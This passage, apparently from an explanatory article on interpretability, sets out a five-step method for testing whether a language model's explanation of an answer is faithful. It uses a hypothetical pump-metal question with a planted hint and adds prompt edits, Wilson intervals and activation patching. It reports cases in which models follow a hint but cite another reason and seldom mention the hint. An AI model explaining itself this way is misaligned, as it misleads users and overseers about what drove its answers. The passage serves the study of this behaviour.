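However, the model was predicting what it would do rather than describing what it had done. The explanation prompt repeated the question, and the researchers patched the states in that repeated question. The timing matters less for a transformer than for a person, because the states at the question do not depend on later text. Still, each model had been trained on one narrow kind of explanation. A model without that training might not use its states in this way when asked "Why Austin?"

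### What a tie leaves open

A model whose explanations are only as accurate as an outsider's inferences from the text may still have used its internal states to produce them. Suppose the model and an outsider each explain 100 of the model's answers, and in 90 cases the real cause is the one a sensible reader would guess. The outsider guesses that cause every time and scores 90. The model uses its internal states, and as a result identifies 4 of the 10 unusual causes but gets 4 of the ordinary ones wrong, so it also scores 90.

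The two might also tie because the outsider is a better reader, which could make up for what it lacks. A result with one prompt may not hold for another, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that extra text could greatly increase a model's use of its cached states. Singh and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the models they tested lack introspection.

If a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do, that is also ambiguous evidence that it is aware of its own processing. Lindsey thinks the advantage comes from having its own learned concepts to work with and doesn't require such awareness. Comparing prediction scores therefore can't replace experiments that change the cached states.

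## How to judge a single explanation, step by step

Suppose a user asks a language model which metal suits the housing of a seawater pump: (A) steel, (B) bronze, (C) aluminium or (D) cast iron. The message opens with "Our chief engineer says B for this one." The model answers "B". When the user asks why, it replies that bronze resists corrosion in seawater. That is true, but the reply leaves out the engineer's recommendation, which may have decided the answer.

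You can test this explanation in five steps. The pump case and all its numbers are hypothetical, and any result from a real study appears with the study's name.

### Step 1: reconstruct the text

The investigator needs the exact text the model had when it wrote the explanation. The best source is the request the harness sent, because the conversation on the screen can differ from it. Here the request still contained the sentence about the chief engineer, so the model had access to the hint. If the harness had dropped that sentence, the investigator could put it back, ask again and see whether the model now mentioned it.

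Saving requests takes almost no effort, but someone has to do it beforehand. As a control, the investigator can rerun the saved request. If none of the new explanations resembles the original, the reconstruction is probably missing something.

A user without the log can copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy whether anyone has given an opinion about the metal. If the model names the chief engineer, it can read the hint. Asking in the original conversation would draw the model's attention to the hint and could change a later explanation.

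How the explanation was requested also matters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of asking models which changes to a text would alter their answers. Keeping the chat history gave the most faithful explanations in 12 of 20 settings. Telling the model to pick out the evidence first made its explanations look more human but made them less faithful.

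### Step 2: sample the answer and the explanation again

The investigator runs the original request 100 times with the same settings, and the model answers "B" 72 times. The usual margin of error for a share is unreliable with so few runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 samples. They recommend a Bayesian range or the Wilson interval:

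(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² / *n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent range. For 72 out of 100, the range is 63 to 80 percent.

The investigator also keeps the answer "B" in place and samples the explanation 100 times. Only two explanations mention the chief engineer. The usual formula gives a range of −0.7 to 4.7 percent, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval is 0.6 to 7 percent.

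A person with only a chat window might regenerate the answer 15 times and get "B" 11 times, which gives a Wilson interval of 48 to 89 percent for the true rate of "B". That interval is wide, but the method still works with so few samples. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals from 15 samples contained the true value about 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the bootstrap, a common alternative.

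At $5 per million input tokens, 100 runs of a 500-token request with a one-letter answer cost about 25 cents. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at $25 per million, the same 100 runs cost about $5. Some services report token probabilities, so a single run is enough there for a one-letter answer without reasoning. A second batch on another day serves as a control. If the share of runs giving a particular answer differs between the batches by more than chance allows, the service itself may have changed.

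### Step 3: change the suspected cause

The investigator now edits the prompt and runs each version 100 times.

| Change to the prompt (hypothetical results) | Answers of B | Answers of D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 |
| Hint removed | 31 | 22 |
| Hint replaced with "Our chief engineer is back on Monday" | 33 | 21 |
| Hint changed to name D | 12 | 58 |
| "Seawater" changed to "fresh water", hint kept | 69 | 11 |

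Removing the hint lowers the share of B by 41 points. An approximate 95 percent range for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂),

or 28 to 54 points. The sentence about Monday is the control. It shows that the drop did not come merely from taking away a sentence about the chief engineer. Changing the hint to D moves the answers to D, so the option it names matters.

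The last row tests the reason the model gave. Changing the water lowers B by only 3 points, with a range from a 10-point rise to a 16-point fall, so corrosion had at most a modest effect while the hint was there. It might matter more without the hint, so the investigator should also change the water with the hint removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise tests that assume each part of a prompt has an independent effect.

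These figures describe the hint's effect over many runs. For the answer the user saw, the chance that the model would have answered "B" without the hint is about 31 / 72, or 43 percent, under the same assumptions as in the Porto example.

*Would this change your answer?* applied this step to real conversations. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. For their evaluation set, they counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it shifted the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. They also discarded edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not recur when an agent made the same edit in different words. An investigation with 10 to 15 such experiments cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the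 model under study.

Those checks matter because models can react to trivial changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an answer, and that unnatural edits may cause behaviour such as refusals. A user can guard against this by trying several neutral rewordings.

If the model reasons before answering, the investigator has to resample the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and added it sentence by sentence to prompts without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. Deleting the hint but keeping the reasoning would therefore leave much of the hint's influence in place.

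### Scoring explanations with prompt edits

Researchers use the same kind of edit to measure faithfulness, which is how well a model's explanations reflect what influenced its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) records whether each edit changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In the pump case, the edit changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it.

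Suppose researchers test 100 edits. Of the 40 that change the answer, the model mentions 30. Of the 60 that don't, it mentions 15. A test that considers only influential edits gives it 75 percent, but a model that mentioned every edit would get 100. The correlation between influence and mention avoids this problem:

(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) = 0.49

A model scores 1 if it mentions exactly the edits that mattered and 0 if it mentions every edit. Cheah and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on a reward based on this measure, and their scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Models trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit had influenced them learned to do so, but still struggled to mention the influence in their explanations. Asking directly about an edit can therefore give a different result from asking an open "Why?"

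This measure needs many cases, so it can't grade a single explanation, such as the one about bronze. Its results also depend on how the prompts are edited. Mayne and colleagues object that planted hints stop being informative as newer models learn to resist them, and that randomly inserted words produce unnatural prompts. They instead compared real cases that differed in at most two features.

### Step 4: patch the state, first for the answer and then for the explanation

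If the model's weights are open, the investigator can use activation patching. For the pump, that means running the prompt that hints at B and an equally long one that hints at D, then copying a state from the D run into the B run. Let *m* be the model's score for D minus its score for B. The effect of the patch is

(*m* after the patch − *m* in the B run) / (*m* in the D run − *m* in the B run).

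With values of 0.7, −2.0 and 1.6, the score is 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75, so the patch has three quarters of the effect of changing the hint. Guo and colleagues scored their patches the same way.

The investigator then keeps the answer "B" in the text, asks the model why, and applies the patch again, this time measuring how far the first words of the explanation shift towards what the model would write if the hint named D. The patch changes the state that produced the answer and leaves the hint sentence unchanged, so it tests whether the explanation uses that state.

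| Intervention (hypothetical results) | Effect on the answer | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State from the D run, just before the answer | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Random vector of the same size, in the same place | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| State from the D run, at the word "aluminium" | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same change, made only at the tokens of "Why did you choose B?" | – | 0.03 |

The irrelevant position has to come after the hint. Before the hint, the two runs have identical states, so a patch there would change nothing and couldn't serve as a control. The last row tests whether it is enough for the concept of D to be active while the model explains. Here the patch clearly affects the answer, but its effect on the explanation is no larger than the controls' effects.

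Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did much the same with real models. In three models, a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the models' states that encoded which option the expert had named, edited the states along that direction just before the answer, and measured the explanation.

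The largest effect, in Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the hint itself. It was larger than the effect of a random direction, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it, so a random vector alone is too weak a control. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B passed the test on one measure, but the edit along the real direction was about 3 times as large as the edit along the scrambled-label direction and 12 times as large as the random one. Ferrara recommends matching random changes by how much they disrupt the model's output, since two vectors of the same length can disrupt it by very different amounts.

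Eftekharizadeh rightly describes a failed test as "not established", because the edits affected one position and the explanation could have drawn on the hint elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, notes that a successful patch doesn't prove that a state is the only cause. Two sites may also work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found that in 171 of 185 runs, patching both sites at once made their predicted interaction more than ten times as visible as patching one at a time.

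Trying every combination of 32 layers and 60 positions takes 1,920 short runs, so the search mainly requires an expert's time. The investigator should choose the layer and position using some prompts and test that choice on others. In the 1B model, one effect seemed real on the questions used to set up the test but disappeared on new ones.

People without the weights cannot do any of this, but with an API that accepts edited conversations, they can keep the answer "B", change the hint to D and sample the explanation again. A different explanation would show that the explanation depends on the hint's text, but not that it uses the earlier state. The edit also makes the hint disagree with the answer, which could change the explanation by itself.

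### Step 5: ask another model to explain the answer

The investigator gives a different model the transcript up to "B" and asks why the first model chose that answer. The second model names the chief engineer in 64 of 100 explanations, while the first model does so in 2 of 100. As a control, the investigator also gives the second model transcripts in which a hint made no difference. If it cites those hints just as often, it is only picking out the most conspicuous sentence.

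We can also compare the explanations by how much each one helps predict the first model's answers. Suppose a third model predicts those answers for 20 edited prompts. It gets 12 right with no explanation, 13 with the first model's own explanation and 17 with the outsider's. An explanation could add at most 8 correct predictions, so the model's own gives 1/8 of the possible improvement and the outsider's gives 5/8.

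Only a large difference is informative in a single case. Mayne and colleagues needed 7,000 pairs of questions to detect the advantage of models' own explanations, which was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on this measure. Randomness also limits the score, so even a predictor who knew all of Qwen3 32B's most likely answers would have scored only 77.8 percent.

Any user can do this step, because it takes little effort and no access to the model's internals. The outsider should have the same text as the model and, for a fair comparison, should have given the same answer.

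### Three misreadings

People may mistake information that can be decoded from a model's internal states for a cause of its answer. A probe would almost certainly find "B" in the states after the hint, because the hint contains it. In Eftekharizadeh's tests, the option named in the hint was about equally easy to decode in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, yet the hint changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often. *Would this change your answer?* found that three tools for reading internal states did not help another model predict which edits would change the answer. Descriptions from one of these tools, a natural language autoencoder, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the answer.

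A correct explanation can also be mistaken for evidence that a model has access to its own processing. If the model had credited the chief engineer, it might have inferred this from the prompt. Given only a description of the case in which a model ignored a tool's wrong result, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 both named the cause first in ten out of ten attempts. For Lindsey, an accurate report must also be grounded in the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it was trained to. A coherent explanation is even weaker evidence. Chacón Sartori (2026) found in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that models tuning a compiler often chose changes that worked but gave coherent, incorrect explanations of why.

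The third mistake is to explain a chance outcome. Suppose someone runs the pump question once with the hint and once without. The chance of getting "B" with the hint and another answer without it is 0.72 × 0.69, or about 50 percent, so the test would fail to show the real effect about half the time. If the hint had no effect and "B" came up 31 percent of the time with or without it, the same pattern would appear in about 21 percent of such tests.

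### From results to a diagnosis

In the pump case, the hint was available and influenced the answers, and patching linked an internal state to those answers, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned the hint. The best diagnosis is that the model used this state but did not report it. It is unknown whether the explanations drew on the state in some unstated way. Without step 4, a user can often tell that a cause was missing, random or unmentioned, but cannot tell a grounded report from a good inference.

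| Diagnosis | Text and prompt edits | Patching | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause withheld | The text at the time of the explanation lacks the cause, and the original prompt shows that it affected the answer | Not needed | The model gives another reason, but may name the cause once the text is restored |
| Cause random | Answers vary between runs, and no plausible edit shifts the shares much | No state accounts for why this option won the draw | The model gives a definite reason anyway |
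| State unused | A probe finds the information, but changing it in the prompt does not shift the answer | The patch affects the answer no more than the controls do | Any mention of the information is wrong about the cause |
| State used but unreported | The cause is in the text, and removing it shifts the answer | The patch affects the answer more than the controls do | The model rarely mentions the cause, whether or not the patch affects its wording |
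| Report grounded in the state | Removing the cause shifts the answer, and the model mentions it mainly when it matters | The patch affects both the answer and the explanation, and the controls affect neither | The reported reason follows the patched state even though the text is the same |
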